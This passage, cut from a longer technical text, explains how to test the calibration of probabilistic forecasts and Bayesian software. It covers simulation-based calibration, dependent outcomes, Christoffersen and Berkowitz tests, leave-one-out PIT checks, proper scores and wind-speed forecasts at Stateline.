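One simulation isn't enough, because it can make a faulty program look better than a correct one. In an example from Talts and colleagues, the parameter has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and the data consist of one observation, equal to the parameter plus an error with variance 1. Suppose the true value is 0 and the observation is 2.1. The correct posterior has a mean of 1.05 and a variance of 0.5, so the true value is 1.5 standard deviations from its mean. A faulty program that used 10 for both variances would give the same mean but a variance of 5, and the true value would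 be only 0.5 standard deviations away. Over many simulations, however, the faulty program's 80% intervals would contain the true value more than 99.9% of the time, and the ranks would cluster in the middle.

An earlier method by Cook, Gelman and Rubin (2006) treated the share of draws below the true value as a continuous PIT value and converted it to the normal scale. This fails when the share is exactly 0 or 1, because the converted value is infinite. With 99 draws, that happens in 2% of simulations even if the software has no errors. Talts and colleagues applied both methods to a simple regression in Stan, a Bayesian program known to handle such models accurately. The older method suggested serious errors, while the ranks were consistent with a uniform distribution.

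"Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration" recommends choosing the number of draws, L, so that the ranks divide evenly into bins. With 1,000 draws there are 1,001 ranks, which can't be divided into 10 or 20 equal groups. With 1,023 draws there are 1,024 ranks, which can be divided into 32 bins of 32. The paper reports that about 20 simulations per bin is a good compromise, so 32 bins would require 640 simulations.

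Researchers now use the method to check new software and new ways of combining analyses. *Modeling truncated and censored data with the diffusion model in Stan* found no systematic departure from uniform ranks in code for data with missing or cut-off values. *Validating uncertainty propagation approaches for two-stage Bayesian spatial models using simulation-based calibration* (2025) tested whether two-stage methods for analysing spatial data carry uncertainty from the first stage into the second.

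### Draws that resemble one another

Most Bayesian software uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, which makes each draw by modifying the one before, so the draws aren't independent and successive ones tend to be similar. This dependence can make a correct program look faulty.

Suppose a program returns nine draws, but the chain stays at each value for three steps, so there are only three different values. The true parameter value can then have only 0, 3, 6 or 9 draws below it, each with probability 25%. With nine independent draws, the end ranks, 0 and 9, would each have probability 10%, and the range of the draws would cover 80% of the true values instead of 50%. If all nine draws are identical, the true value is always below or above all of them.

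Talts and colleagues show such a histogram, with spikes at both ends. It can look like the U shape produced by a posterior that is too narrow, although the long-run distribution of the draws is correct. Säilynoja and colleagues explain the usual remedy, which is to thin the chain by keeping only one draw in every few, so that the remaining draws are approximately independent. In the example, keeping every third draw leaves three independent values, and each rank from 0 to 3 has the correct probability of 25%.

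Passing shows only that the program computes the posterior consistently with the chosen prior and model. Talts and colleagues stress that the model may still be wrong about the world, which only real data can reveal. With real data, as with any forecast, testing the model on an observation used to fit it would pull the PIT value towards 1/2, as *LOO-PIT predictive model checking* (2026) warns. Forecasting each observation from the others avoids this.

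## When outcomes or forecasts are dependent

If outcomes tend to rise or fall together, the expected count below a predicted quantile stays the same, but the count varies more from one record to the next. A count that would be surprising if the outcomes were independent may then be ordinary.

Suppose a forecaster predicts the temperature in ten cities on each of ten days. Each of the 100 outcomes gets an entry of 1 if it is at or below the 10% quantile of its forecast and 0 otherwise. A cold spell reaches all the cities at once, so entries from the same day have correlation ρ. Entries from different days are independent.

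The variance formula used earlier for students who answered the same questions applies here too. To derive it, let a group have m entries, each equal to 1 with probability p. The variance of the group's total is the sum of the m variances, each p(1 − p), and the covariances of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs, each ρp(1 − p):

mp(1 − p) + m(m − 1)ρp(1 − p) = mp(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

With n entries there are n/m independent groups, so the variance of the whole count is

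np(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

If ρ is 0.3 and each group has ten entries, the factor in brackets is 3.7, and the standard deviation of the count rises from 3 to 3 × √3.7 ≈ 5.8. A count of 17 is then only 1.2 standard deviations above the expected 10. The p-value is about 0.23, compared with 0.041 from the exact binomial test, so the count is now only weak evidence of miscalibration. The 100 forecasts carry about as much information as 27 independent ones.

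Adding cities would hardly help, because with ten days the share of outcomes below the 10% quantile has a standard deviation of at least √(0.09 × 0.3/10), or 5.2 percentage points, however many cities there are. Adding days would lower that minimum, since each day brings new weather.

The checker usually doesn't know ρ, but the daily counts contain information about it. Here are two invented records, each with 17 outcomes below the 10% quantile.

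| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First record | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 17 |
| Second record | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 7 | 1 | 17 |

The expected count is 1 a day. If the days are independent, the squared deviations from 1, added over the ten days, estimate the variance of the total. They add up to 9 in the first record, which is what the binomial formula gives, and to 67 in the second. The standard deviations are therefore 3.0 and 8.2. In the second record, two cold days account for most of the excess, and the total is less than one standard deviation too high. (With only ten days, these estimates are rough.)

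### Forecasts with overlapping horizons

In the random walk used earlier, the errors of two h-day-ahead forecasts issued k days apart share h − k of their h daily steps, so they have correlation (h − k)/h. The ones and zeros are less strongly correlated than the errors. For example, when the errors have correlation 0.5, the ones and zeros for the 10% quantile have correlation 0.25.

Let ρₖ be the correlation between entries k days apart. There are n − k such pairs, so the variance of the count is

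np(1 − p) × [1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/n)ρₖ], summed over k from 1 to h − 1.

The table applies this to 100 correct daily forecasts of the random walk. The p-values are for a count of 17 and use the normal approximation.

| Days ahead | Standard deviation of the count | p-value for 17 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 3.7 | 0.056 |
| 5 | 5.3 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 7.3 | 0.34 |

Even calibrated forecasts can show this dependence. Under the definition of calibration that Arnold and colleagues use for h-day-ahead forecasts, each PIT value must be uniform given the PIT values already available when the forecaster issues the forecast. The definition doesn't restrict how PIT values less than h days apart depend on one another.

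One remedy is subsampling, which splits the PIT values into h series, each made of every h-th value, and tests each series separately. Diebold and colleagues suggest testing each series at level α/h. Rejecting the forecasts if any series fails then gives a false alarm rate of at most α, but the test loses power. For example, one hundred ten-day-ahead forecasts become ten series of ten, each tested at the 0.5% level. A series then fails for having too many outcomes below their 10% quantiles only if at least 5 of its 10 outcomes fall there. Diebold and colleagues call the method inefficient but expect little harm in finance, where the records are very long.

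Block resampling uses the whole record. The checker cuts the list of ones and zeros into blocks of consecutive entries, draws blocks at random with replacement until the new list is as long as the original, and counts the ones. Repeating this thousands of times shows how much the count varies when neighbouring entries stay together. The blocks must be longer than the forecast horizon and there must be many of them, so the record must be many times longer than the horizon.

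The checker can also estimate the variance directly by putting estimated correlations into the formula above. The usual version, due to Newey and West, gives less weight to pairs that are further apart, which prevents the estimated variance from being negative. Wu and Griffin use it to compare the scores of one-step-ahead forecasts. Their rule gives four lags for a sample of 100, which is too few for ten-day-ahead forecasts because their entries are correlated up to nine days apart. In the random walk, four lags would give a standard deviation of about 5.3 instead of 7.3, so the test would still reject too many correct forecasts.

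### An epidemic in several countries

Epidemic forecasts have both problems, because they are usually made several weeks ahead and a new variant can raise cases in many countries at once. Bosse and colleagues use the example of COVID-19 forecasts from the European Forecast Hub between May and September 2021, when the Delta variant was spreading through Europe. The baseline model's 90% intervals contained 73% of the 128 outcomes for cases and 99% of the 128 for deaths.

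If the 128 forecasts were independent, the shortfall for cases would be more than six standard deviations. We can allow for dependence by testing the same miss rate of 27% in a smaller independent sample. Six misses in 22 forecasts give a two-sided p-value of 0.037, while four in 15 give 0.11. The evidence that the intervals for cases were too narrow therefore holds if the 128 forecasts are worth at least about 20 independent ones. That is plausible but not certain, because the data span only about 20 weeks and the weeks are related.

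The evidence that the intervals for deaths were too wide is weaker. Twenty-two independent forecasts with correct 90% intervals have no misses about 10% of the time. A few quiet months in several countries could produce the high coverage even if the intervals were correct.

### Exceedances that cluster

Ideal one-step-ahead forecasts give independent PIT values, so dependence among the values is a sign of a fault. A bank whose exceedances come in runs has probably failed to raise its risk estimates when the market became volatile, even if the total number of exceedances is right. Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating interval forecasts*, objected that most earlier work tested only overall coverage and assumed that the size of forecast errors didn't vary over time.

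Christoffersen's test checks whether an exceedance is more likely on the day after another exceedance. Suppose a bank forecasts the 95% quantile of its loss on 501 days, and the loss exceeds the forecast on 25 of them, almost exactly the expected number. Sorting the 500 pairs of consecutive days by whether each day had an exceedance gives four transition counts.

| | No exceedance next day | Exceedance next day | Share followed by an exceedance |
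|---|---|---|---|
| After no exceedance | 455 | 20 | 4.2% |
| After an exceedance | 20 | 5 | 20% |

Write n₀₀, n₀₁, n₁₀ and n₁₁ for these counts, where the first digit is 1 if the earlier day had an exceedance and the second is 1 if the later day did. Let π₀₁ = n₀₁/(n₀₀ + n₀₁) and π₁₁ = n₁₁/(n₁₀ + n₁₁) be the two shares, and let π be the overall share, here 25/500 = 5%. Like Kupiec's test, this one compares how well two explanations fit the data:

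LR = 2 × [n₀₀ ln(1 − π₀₁) + n₀₁ ln π₀₁ + n₁₀ ln(1 − π₁₁) + n₁₁ ln π₁₁ − (n₀₀ + n₁₀) ln(1 − π) − (n₀₁ + n₁₁) ln π].

The first four terms allow a different exceedance rate after each kind of day, and the last two use the same rate throughout. In the example,

LR = 2 × (−95.43 + 99.26) = 7.65.

If exceedances are independent, LR approximately follows the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, so the p-value is 0.006. Adding Kupiec's statistic to LR gives a joint test of the exceedance rate and independence, with two degrees of freedom. Kupiec's statistic is zero here because the observed rate is exactly 5%, so the joint p-value is 0.022.

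The test can miss clusters in which exceedances are two or three days apart, because it compares only consecutive days. It also has very little data to use at the 99% level, where a correct model will rarely have two exceedances in a row. In *Backtesting Value-at-Risk*, Christoffersen and Pelletier (2003) tested the waiting times between exceedances instead. Clustering produces too many short waits and too many long ones, even when the exceedances are not on consecutive days. They acknowledge in the abstract that the 1998 tests have relatively little power in samples of realistic size.

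### Berkowitz's test on the normal scale

A test of exceedances discards most of the information in the PIT values. In *Testing Density Forecasts, With Applications to Risk Management*, Berkowitz (2001) proposed a test that uses their sizes. The checker converts each PIT value u to z = Φ⁻¹(u), the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability u. A PIT value of 0.5 becomes 0, and one of 0.975 becomes 1.96. If the PIT values are uniform and independent, the z values are standard normal and independent.

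The test then fits a model in which each day's value depends partly on the previous day's:

zₜ − μ = ρ(zₜ₋₁ − μ) + εₜ,

where εₜ is normal with mean zero and variance σ². If the forecasts are right, μ = 0, ρ = 0 and σ² = 1. The likelihood-ratio statistic compares the best-fitting values with these and approximately follows the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. For a long record, it is close to

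LR ≈ n × [μ² + (s² − 1 − ln s²) − ln(1 − ρ²)],

where μ, s² and ρ are now the estimated mean, variance and day-to-day correlation of the z values. The three parts measure errors in the centre, errors in the width and dependence over time.

Suppose 100 z values have a mean of 0.1, a standard deviation of 1.15 and a correlation of 0.2. The parts are 1.0, 4.3 and 4.1, and their sum of 9.4 has a p-value of 0.025. The last part alone, with one degree of freedom, tests independence.

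*Evaluating the Forecasts of Risk Models* (Berkowitz, 1998), an earlier working paper, uses simulations to compare the test with counts of exceedances. The portfolio consisted of three call options, and the faulty model assumed that their value changes in proportion to the share price. With 100 observations, the new test detected the fault 88% of the time. Using exceedances at the 95% level, the ordinary coverage test never detected it, and Christoffersen's test did so less than 1% of the time. The advantage was smaller when the model's fault was ignoring changes in volatility, which the new test detected about 46% of the time with 250 observations. The new test also rejected correct models too often, in 7% to 11% of simulations instead of 5%.

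Berkowitz's test checks only the mean, variance and day-to-day correlation of the z values, so badly wrong forecasts can pass it. Suppose every PIT value is either 0.16 or 0.84, at random with equal probability. The z values are then −1 or 1, with mean 0, variance 1 and no correlation, and the forecasts pass. For this reason, Ghalanos adds a separate test of normality in *BerkowitzTest*, the documentation for a software version. *Evaluating Risk Models with Likelihood Ratio Tests* describes three cases important in risk management where such tests miss wrong forecasts, and recommends combining these tests with other diagnostic tests. Wu and Griffin do this in their 2026 evaluation by adding several tests of uniformity and a test of correlations up to four periods apart.

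### Parameters fitted to the outcomes under test

When we fit a forecast to the same outcomes we use to test it, the count varies less than the binomial distribution predicts. Suppose we fit a normal distribution to 100 independent outcomes and count how many fall below its 10% quantile. If the outcomes happen to be low, more of them than usual fall below the true 10% quantile. But the fitted mean is then low too, which lowers the fitted quantile, so some of those outcomes are no longer below it.

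To calculate the effect, measure the outcomes in standard deviations from their true mean. The true 10% quantile is z = −1.28, where the height of the normal density is φ = 0.1755. Suppose first that the checker estimates only the mean, using the average outcome ȳ. This moves the quantile by ȳ and changes the count by about nφȳ. Since ȳ has variance 1/n, the change has variance nφ². Its covariance with the count at the true quantile is −nφ², because low outcomes raise that count and lower ȳ. The variance of the fitted count is therefore approximately

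np(1 − p) + nφ² − 2nφ² = n[p(1 − p) − φ²].

With 100 outcomes, the variance of the count is 5.9 instead of 9. Estimating the standard deviation as well lowers the variance by another nφ²z²/2, to 3.4, so the standard deviation of the count is 1.8 instead of 3. The two-sided binomial test would then reject a correct model well under 1% of the time.

Fitting the model to earlier outcomes avoids this problem, but any error in the estimated parameters then affects every later forecast. If the checker estimates the mean and standard deviation from 100 earlier outcomes and tests the forecasts on 100 new ones, the standard deviation of the count rises to 3.8, and a 5% test rejects about 12% of the time.

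Diebold and colleagues deliberately left this uncertainty out. They wanted a method that also works for forecasts without a model behind them, such as survey forecasts, and they expected estimation errors to be negligible in the large samples common in finance. The errors do shrink as samples grow, but the test also becomes more sensitive to small errors. In the normal example, the 12% depends on the ratio of the two sample sizes, so it is the same when 4,000 outcomes are tested after fitting to 4,000.

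### Leave-one-out forecasts

Patients in a trial or schools in a survey have no natural order, so each one can't be forecast from those that came before. The usual alternative is to fit the model to all the outcomes except one, forecast the one left out, and repeat for each outcome. No forecast uses the outcome it predicts, but the forecasts share nearly all of their data.

The smallest example has two outcomes with an unknown mean and a known variance of 1. Each outcome's forecast is a normal distribution centred on the other outcome, with a variance of 2 to allow for the uncertain mean. Each PIT value is uniform, but the two values always add up to 1, so exactly one outcome is below its predicted median. The same happens when both outcomes are compared with a single normal distribution centred on their average.

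With n outcomes, any two of these forecast errors have correlation −1/(n − 1). For a single group of all n outcomes, m = n, so the factor 1 + (m − 1)ρ is zero and the errors always add up to zero. Counts below a quantile still vary, but less than the binomial formula implies. The empirical CDF of the PIT values therefore stays too close to the diagonal, and ordinary tests reject too rarely.

In March 2026, Herman Tesso and Aki Vehtari analysed this dependence in *LOO-PIT predictive model checking*. Its strength depends on how complex the model is relative to the amount of data. Each fitted parameter restricts the PIT values in one more way. A fitted overall mean prevents them from all being high together, and a separate level for each school does the same within each school. Complexity here means the effective number of parameters, which can be smaller than the actual number if the model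 pulls the schools' levels towards one another.

If the complexity stays the same as the sample grows, the correlation between any two PIT values shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so Tesso and Vehtari's conclusion that the dependence vanishes is true for each pair. But the number of pairs grows in proportion to n², so the effect on a count need not vanish. In the normal example with a fitted mean, the count has only about two thirds of the binomial variance, however large the sample.

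Their solution is to calculate many separate p-values and combine them in a way that tolerates dependence. They offer three versions:

- The beta version compares the k-th smallest PIT value with its Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution, for every k.
- The binomial version compares the number of PIT values at or below each of a set of levels with its binomial distribution.
- The single-value version gives each PIT value u the p-value 2 × min(u, 1 − u), which is small only if u is close to 0 or 1.

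To combine the p-values, they convert each one to

t = tan((0.5 − p)π)

and take the average, T. If p is uniform, t follows the Cauchy distribution, a bell-like curve with extremely heavy tails. Liu and Xie proved in 2020 that correlations between the p-values hardly affect the far tail of T, so for small significance levels the checker can compare T with the same Cauchy distribution. Suppose that ten of 100 p-values are 0.001 and the rest are 0.5. Each of the ten gives a t of about 318 and the others give 0, so T is 31.8 and the combined p-value is 0.01. A Bonferroni correction, which uses only the smallest p-value, would give 0.1.

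Tesso and Vehtari tested the methods on simulated data from 50 groups. The model had a separate level for each group and a flexible curve with a varying number of terms. It described the data well, so a test at the 5% level should have rejected it in about 5% of the 5,000 simulations for each setting.

| Outcomes | Terms in the curve | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | Anderson–Darling | Beta | Binomial | Single-value |
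|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 12 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 5.0% |
| 500 | 12 | 0.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% | 1.3% | 4.7% |
| 750 | 12 | 0.1% | 5.6% | 6.8% | 4.2% | 5.2% |
| 500 | 48 | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.1% | 4.8% |

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test almost never rejected, even with 750 outcomes. The beta and binomial versions also rejected too rarely when the model was complex for the amount of data, because combining the p-values allows for dependence between them but doesn't correct the individual p-values. Only the single-value version's rejection rate stayed close to 5% throughout.

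That version was also the best at detecting data with heavier tails than the model's. But all three new tests had almost no power against data with lighter tails, which produce too few PIT values near 0 and 1. Tesso and Vehtari recommend the beta version as the default and the single-value version for checking the tails.

A simpler method, which they suggest trying first, draws one set of parameter values at random from the posterior and calculates all the PIT values from it. In the same simulations, this method rejected the model 4.4% to 6.0% of the time. The normal example shows that it works because the random draw adds nφ² to the variance of the count, the same amount that fitting the mean removed.

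Stan's guide to the plotting package bayesplot now recommends the new tests for most applications, but for the time being the package still defaults to the band that assumes independence.

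## What a uniform result does not show

Many wrong forecasts produce uniform PIT values, as correct ones do. *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions* (Pion and Vazquez, 2025) makes this point about models that interpolate between known values, and adds that uniformity does not penalise needlessly wide distributions. Collecting more outcomes does not help, because a forecaster whose PIT values really are uniform will pass a test of uniformity as often as a perfect forecaster.

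### Four forecasters with flat histograms

Gneiting and colleagues simulated 10,000 days of weather. Each day has a state μ, drawn from the standard normal distribution, and the outcome is μ plus an independent standard normal error. Four forecasters predict the outcome:

- The ideal forecaster knows μ and issues the true distribution, which is normal with mean μ and variance 1.
- The climatological forecaster ignores μ and always issues a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2.
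- The unfocused forecaster knows μ but issues an equal mixture of the true distribution and a copy of it, shifted up or down by 1 at random.
- Hamill's forecaster, based on the example from Thomas Hamill's guide to rank histograms, picks one of three faults at random each day. The mean is too high by 0.5, or too low by 0.5, or the mean is right but the standard deviation is 1.3 instead of 1.

All four PIT histograms looked flat, and the coverage of the prediction intervals was close to the stated levels.

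| Stated level | Ideal | Climatological | Unfocused | Hamill's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51.2% | 51.3% | 50.1% | 50.9% |
| 90% | 90.0% | 90.7% | 90.1% | 89.5% |

The unfocused forecaster has the best coverage overall. With 10,000 outcomes, the coverage of correct 50% intervals has a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, so the ideal forecaster's 51.2% is 2.4 standard deviations above 50%. A binomial test of the 50% intervals would have rejected the ideal forecaster and passed the unfocused one.

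The climatological forecaster's PIT values are exactly uniform. Each outcome is the sum of two independent standard normal numbers, so over all days the outcomes follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2. The forecaster issues this same distribution, so the proof for a single distribution applies. The days are independent, so the PIT values are too, and a test for dependence won't detect anything either.

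The proof for the unfocused forecaster takes one more step. Measure outcomes from μ, and let Φ be the standard normal CDF. When the shift is upwards, the forecast CDF at x is

½[Φ(x) + Φ(x − 1)].

The downward forecast is the upward forecast moved down by 1, so if x is the p quantile of the upward forecast, x − 1 is the p quantile of the downward forecast. The true probabilities of an outcome below these two quantiles are Φ(x) and Φ(x − 1). Both shifts are equally likely, so a PIT value is at or below p with probability ½[Φ(x) + Φ(x − 1)]. This is the upward forecast's CDF at x, which equals p. At the 10% level, for example, the true probabilities are 17.4% and 2.6%, which average 10%.

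Hamill's forecaster is not quite calibrated. If z is the standard normal p quantile, a PIT value is at or below p with probability

⅓[Φ(z + 0.5) + Φ(z − 0.5) + Φ(1.3z)].

Gneiting and colleagues analyzed an example in which the probability that the PIT value is at most p differs from p by no more than 0.0032. The gap is largest near the 3% and 97% quantiles. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov critical value at the 5% level falls to 0.0032 only at about 180,000 outcomes. A one-sided binomial test at the 3% quantile would have 80% power with about 18,000 outcomes, but only if the checker had chosen that quantile in advance.

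### How errors cancel in a count

Suppose 100 forecasts each give a 10% quantile. In half of them, the quantile is so low that outcomes never fall below it, and in the other half it is so high that 20% of outcomes do. The expected number of outcomes below the quantile is 50 × 0 + 50 × 0.2 = 10, the same as if every forecast were correct.

The count is also less variable than it should be. If the true rates pᵢ average p and the outcomes are independent, the variance of the count is

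Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) = np(1 − p) − Σ (pᵢ − p)².

Here the variance of the count is 9 − 100 × 0.1² = 8, compared with 9 for correct forecasts. The exact two-sided test at the 5% level therefore rejects these badly wrong forecasts only 3.3% of the time, less often than the 4.4% for correct ones.

The variance falls only because exactly half of the forecasts are of each type. If a separate coin toss decides each forecast's type, as it does for the unfocused forecaster, each outcome falls below its quantile with probability 10%, independently of the others, and the count is exactly binomial.

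### A hierarchy of calibration

In June 2026, Resin and colleagues described how various definitions of calibration are related. The main definitions differ in which cases the checker groups together.

| Property | Cases in each group | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-calibration | The same entire forecast | The outcomes follow that forecast |
| Conditional exceedance calibration | The same predicted p quantile | A share p of PIT values is at or below p, for every p |
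| Threshold calibration | The same forecast probability of an outcome at or below t | That share of outcomes is at or below t, for every t |
| Probabilistic calibration | All cases | The PIT values are uniform |
| Marginal calibration | All cases | The average forecast probability of an outcome at or below t equals the share of such outcomes, for every t |

(Quantile calibration is a slightly weaker form of the second property that does without randomised PIT values.)

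Auto-calibration implies all the other forms of calibration. Averaging over the groups shows that conditional exceedance calibration implies probabilistic calibration and that threshold calibration implies marginal calibration. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* shows that conditional exceedance calibration and threshold calibration are equivalent if all the forecast CDFs are continuous and strictly increasing over the same range. For yes-or-no outcomes, probabilistic calibration is equivalent to auto-calibration, so uniform randomised PIT values imply auto-calibration.

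The climatological forecaster is auto-calibrated. Someone who knows only that forecast can use its probabilities as stated, although someone who knows μ could do much better. The unfocused forecaster isn't even marginally calibrated. It assigns an average probability of 17.2% to outcomes below −1.5, but only 14.4% of outcomes are that low. Plotting the average forecast CDF against the empirical CDF of the outcomes therefore reveals a fault that the PIT values cannot.

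Some forecasts pass both unconditional checks and are still wrong. Suppose a courier arrives between noon and 3 p.m. A forecaster gives a probability to each of the three hours, spreads it evenly within the hour, and issues each of the following forecasts a third of the time. The numbers come from an example in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*.

| Forecast for the three hours | True probabilities | PIT ≤ 0.25 | PIT ≤ 0.5 | PIT ≤ 0.75 |
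|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 25%, 25% | 50%, 10%, 40% | 25% | 50% | 60% |
| 25%, 50%, 25% | 10%, 80%, 10% | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| 25%, 25%, 50% | 40%, 10%, 50% | 40% | 50% | 75% |
| Average | | 25% | 50% | 75% |

Between these levels, the probabilities in each row rise in a straight line, so the average equals p at every level and the PIT values are uniform. The forecasts are also marginally calibrated, because the average forecast probability for each hour is one third, and a third of the arrivals fall in each hour. But after the second forecast, the courier comes in the middle hour 80% of the time, not the forecast 50%. Checking threshold calibration at 1 p.m. and 2 p.m. would also miss this, but checking it at 1:30 would reveal a problem, because the forecasts give probabilities of 62.5%, 50% and 37.5% that the courier has come by then, while the true probabilities are 55%, 50% and 45%.

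### Why the stronger properties are hard to test

With only three different forecasts, the checker can group the cases by forecast. Real forecasts of continuous quantities rarely repeat, so each group would contain a single outcome. This is why Resin and colleagues call auto-calibration "very difficult, if not impossible, to check" for such quantities. For the conditional properties, the cases in a group need to share only one number, such as the predicted 10% quantile, but the checker must still pool cases with similar values and repeat the check at many levels or thresholds.

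*A Kernel-Based Conditional Two-Sample Test Using Nearest Neighbors* (2024) describes a test of the whole forecast when the outcomes are categories. The checker draws an artificial outcome from each forecast and tests whether the real and artificial outcomes have the same distribution, given the forecast. This requires enough similar forecasts, but they don't have to be identical.

A much simpler check uses only the forecast means. *Score-based calibration testing for multivariate forecast distributions* (2022) traces the idea behind auto-calibration to economists of the 1960s, who plotted outcomes against mean forecasts and expected the points to scatter around the 45-degree line. If forecasts are auto-calibrated, a regression of the outcomes on the forecast means has a slope of 1.

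For the unfocused forecaster, the forecast mean is μ plus or minus 0.5. This mean has variance 1.25 and covariance 1 with the outcome, so the slope is 1/1.25 = 0.8. About 190 outcomes are enough to detect this with 80% power, although no number of PIT values would reveal the fault. For Hamill's forecaster the slope is 0.86, which takes about 380 outcomes to detect instead of tens of thousands. The check doesn't work for the climatological forecaster, whose forecast mean never changes. A slope of 1 is only one consequence of auto-calibration, and it provides no information about the widths or tails of the forecasts.

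### Checks within groups

Valentin considers the worst failure for safety to be a forecaster that is overconfident when it claims to be certain and too cautious otherwise, because the two errors can cancel in the overall coverage. The suggested remedy is to sort the forecasts into three to ten bins by predicted standard deviation and run an ordinary calibration test in each bin.

This works well on Hamill's forecaster. The 90% intervals contain 96.7% of outcomes for the widest third of the forecasts and 85.8% for the other two thirds. The average over all forecasts is 89.4%, which is close to the nominal 90%.

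The unfocused forecaster would pass because all its distributions have the same width, so the checker would have to group them by their means instead. Other natural groups are seasons, places or types of patient. The checker must fix any groups in advance and assign each case using only what was known before the outcome.

Checking each group separately requires many more outcomes. Suppose we want to detect, with 80% power, a group whose 90% intervals contain only 80% of outcomes. A one-sided test of a single group at the 5% level needs 69 outcomes. With five groups, a Bonferroni correction tests each at the 1% level, which needs about 107 outcomes per group, or 535 in all. With ten groups, the total is about 1,230. Most of the increase comes from splitting the data. The correction is only slightly stricter than necessary because, as Valentin notes, the groups contain different outcomes, so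 the tests are independent.

A regression avoids hard boundaries between groups. Cucuzzella, Izbicki and Lee (2026), in *Trustworthy Predictive Distributions for Tail Events with Semiparametric Diagnostic Transport Maps*, estimate how the distribution of PIT values depends on known features x of each case. They write

G(p | x) = P(PIT value ≤ p, given x).

If the forecasts are right given x, the probability that a PIT value is at or below p, given x, equals p for every p and x. The climatological forecaster does not meet this condition when the feature is μ. For example, when μ = 1, only 16% of its PIT values are at or below 0.5.

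This check is stricter than auto-calibration. Resin and colleagues leave such properties out of their hierarchy because those depend on information beyond the forecasts and outcomes, contrary to Dawid's principle. A forecaster who fails the check may be honest but have missed a useful feature.

A flexible regression needs many outcomes near each value of x. Cucuzzella and colleagues warn that the estimate becomes unstable where data are sparse, which is often where extreme events occur. They therefore assume that G has a simple shape with a few parameters, and let only those parameters vary freely with x. They apply the method to the US National Hurricane Center's 24-hour forecasts of storm strength. Assuming a shape reduces the noise, but if the shape is wrong, some of the miscalibration remains however much data there is.

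### Sharpness and proper scores

Calibration checks can't rank the ideal and climatological forecasters, but interval widths can. The average width of the 90% intervals is 3.29 for the ideal forecaster and 4.65 for the climatological forecaster. Gneiting and colleagues therefore recommend reporting prediction interval widths alongside any calibration check.

If calibration means only uniform PIT values, however, the sharpest calibrated forecaster isn't always the best. Suppose outcomes are normal with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on half of the days (the variable days) and ¼ on the other half (the calm days). A forecaster issues an equal mixture of normal distributions with mean 0 and standard deviations of 1 and ½ on variable days, and the same shape at half the width, with standard deviations of ½ and ¼, on calm days. The PIT values are uniform over all days, for the same reason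 as the unfocused forecaster's. But the forecast variances average 0.39, while the true ones average 0.53. This forecaster is sharper than the ideal one because the forecasts are too narrow on the variable days, which contribute most to the average variance.

A proper scoring rule avoids this problem by judging calibration and sharpness together. It gives each forecast a penalty that depends on the outcome, and no forecast has a lower expected penalty than the true distribution. The logarithmic score is −ln f(y), where f(y) is the forecast density at the outcome. To see that it is proper, let g be the true density. Since ln a ≤ a − 1 for any positive a, the average of ln(f(y)/g(y)) over outcomes drawn from g is at most

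∫ g(y) × (f(y)/g(y) − 1) dy = ∫ f(y) dy − ∫ g(y) dy,

which is at most 1 − 1 = 0. So no forecast f has a higher average ln f(y) than g does.

The logarithmic score can be dominated by a few outcomes that the forecaster considered nearly impossible. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is less sensitive to them. It is

∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx,

where the last term is 0 for x below the outcome and 1 from the outcome upwards. It measures how far the forecast CDF is from the step that a perfectly certain and correct forecaster would have drawn. It is in the units of the outcome, and for a forecast that consists of a single number it equals the absolute error.

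Gneiting and colleagues give these results for their four forecasters.

| Forecaster | Average width of 90% intervals | Logarithmic score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 3.29 | 1.41 | 0.56 |
| Hamill's | 3.62 | 1.52 | 0.61 |
| Unfocused | 3.68 | 1.53 | 0.63 |
| Climatological | 4.65 | 1.75 | 0.78 |

Both scores rank the ideal forecaster first and the climatological forecaster last, although the climatological forecaster is auto-calibrated and the two ranked just above it are not. Those two are biased, but they know μ, which makes them more useful here. A score alone can't show whether a forecaster is biased or lacks information, or whether its probabilities match the observed frequencies, so it doesn't replace the calibration check.

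### Wind at Stateline

Gneiting and colleagues also compared three real methods of predicting wind speed at the Stateline wind energy centre, on the border of Oregon and Washington. Each method predicted the hourly average speed two hours ahead, and the comparison covered 5,136 forecasts from May to November 2003.

The persistence method predicts that the wind speed will stay at its latest value, then adds each of its 19 most recent errors to that value to get a distribution. The autoregressive method fits a daily cycle and a standard time-series model to the past 40 days. The regime-switching method also uses measurements from two other weather towers and has separate models for different wind patterns.

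| Method | Coverage of 50% intervals | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width of 90% intervals (m/s) | CRPS (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 50.9% | 89.2% | 7.51 | 1.20 |
| Autoregressive | 55.6% | 90.4% | 6.55 | 1.12 |
| Regime-switching | 51.2% | 88.4% | 5.31 | 0.97 |

Someone who relied on binomial tests of coverage would have chosen persistence, the worst method, because it is the only one that passes at both the 50% and 90% levels. The autoregressive method fails at 50%, where its coverage is eight standard deviations too high. The regime-switching method fails at 90%, where its coverage is 3.8 standard deviations too low. If the forecasts are ideal, overlapping two-hour horizons can at most double the variance of the count, and the regime-switching method's coverage would still be 2.7 standard deviations too low.

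But the regime-switching method's 90% intervals are 29% narrower than persistence's, and its CRPS is 19% lower. It also had a lower CRPS than the autoregressive method in all seven months, which would happen with probability 1/128 if the two methods were equally good and the months were independent. A wind farm would do better with the regime-switching forecasts, despite their small shortfall in coverage.

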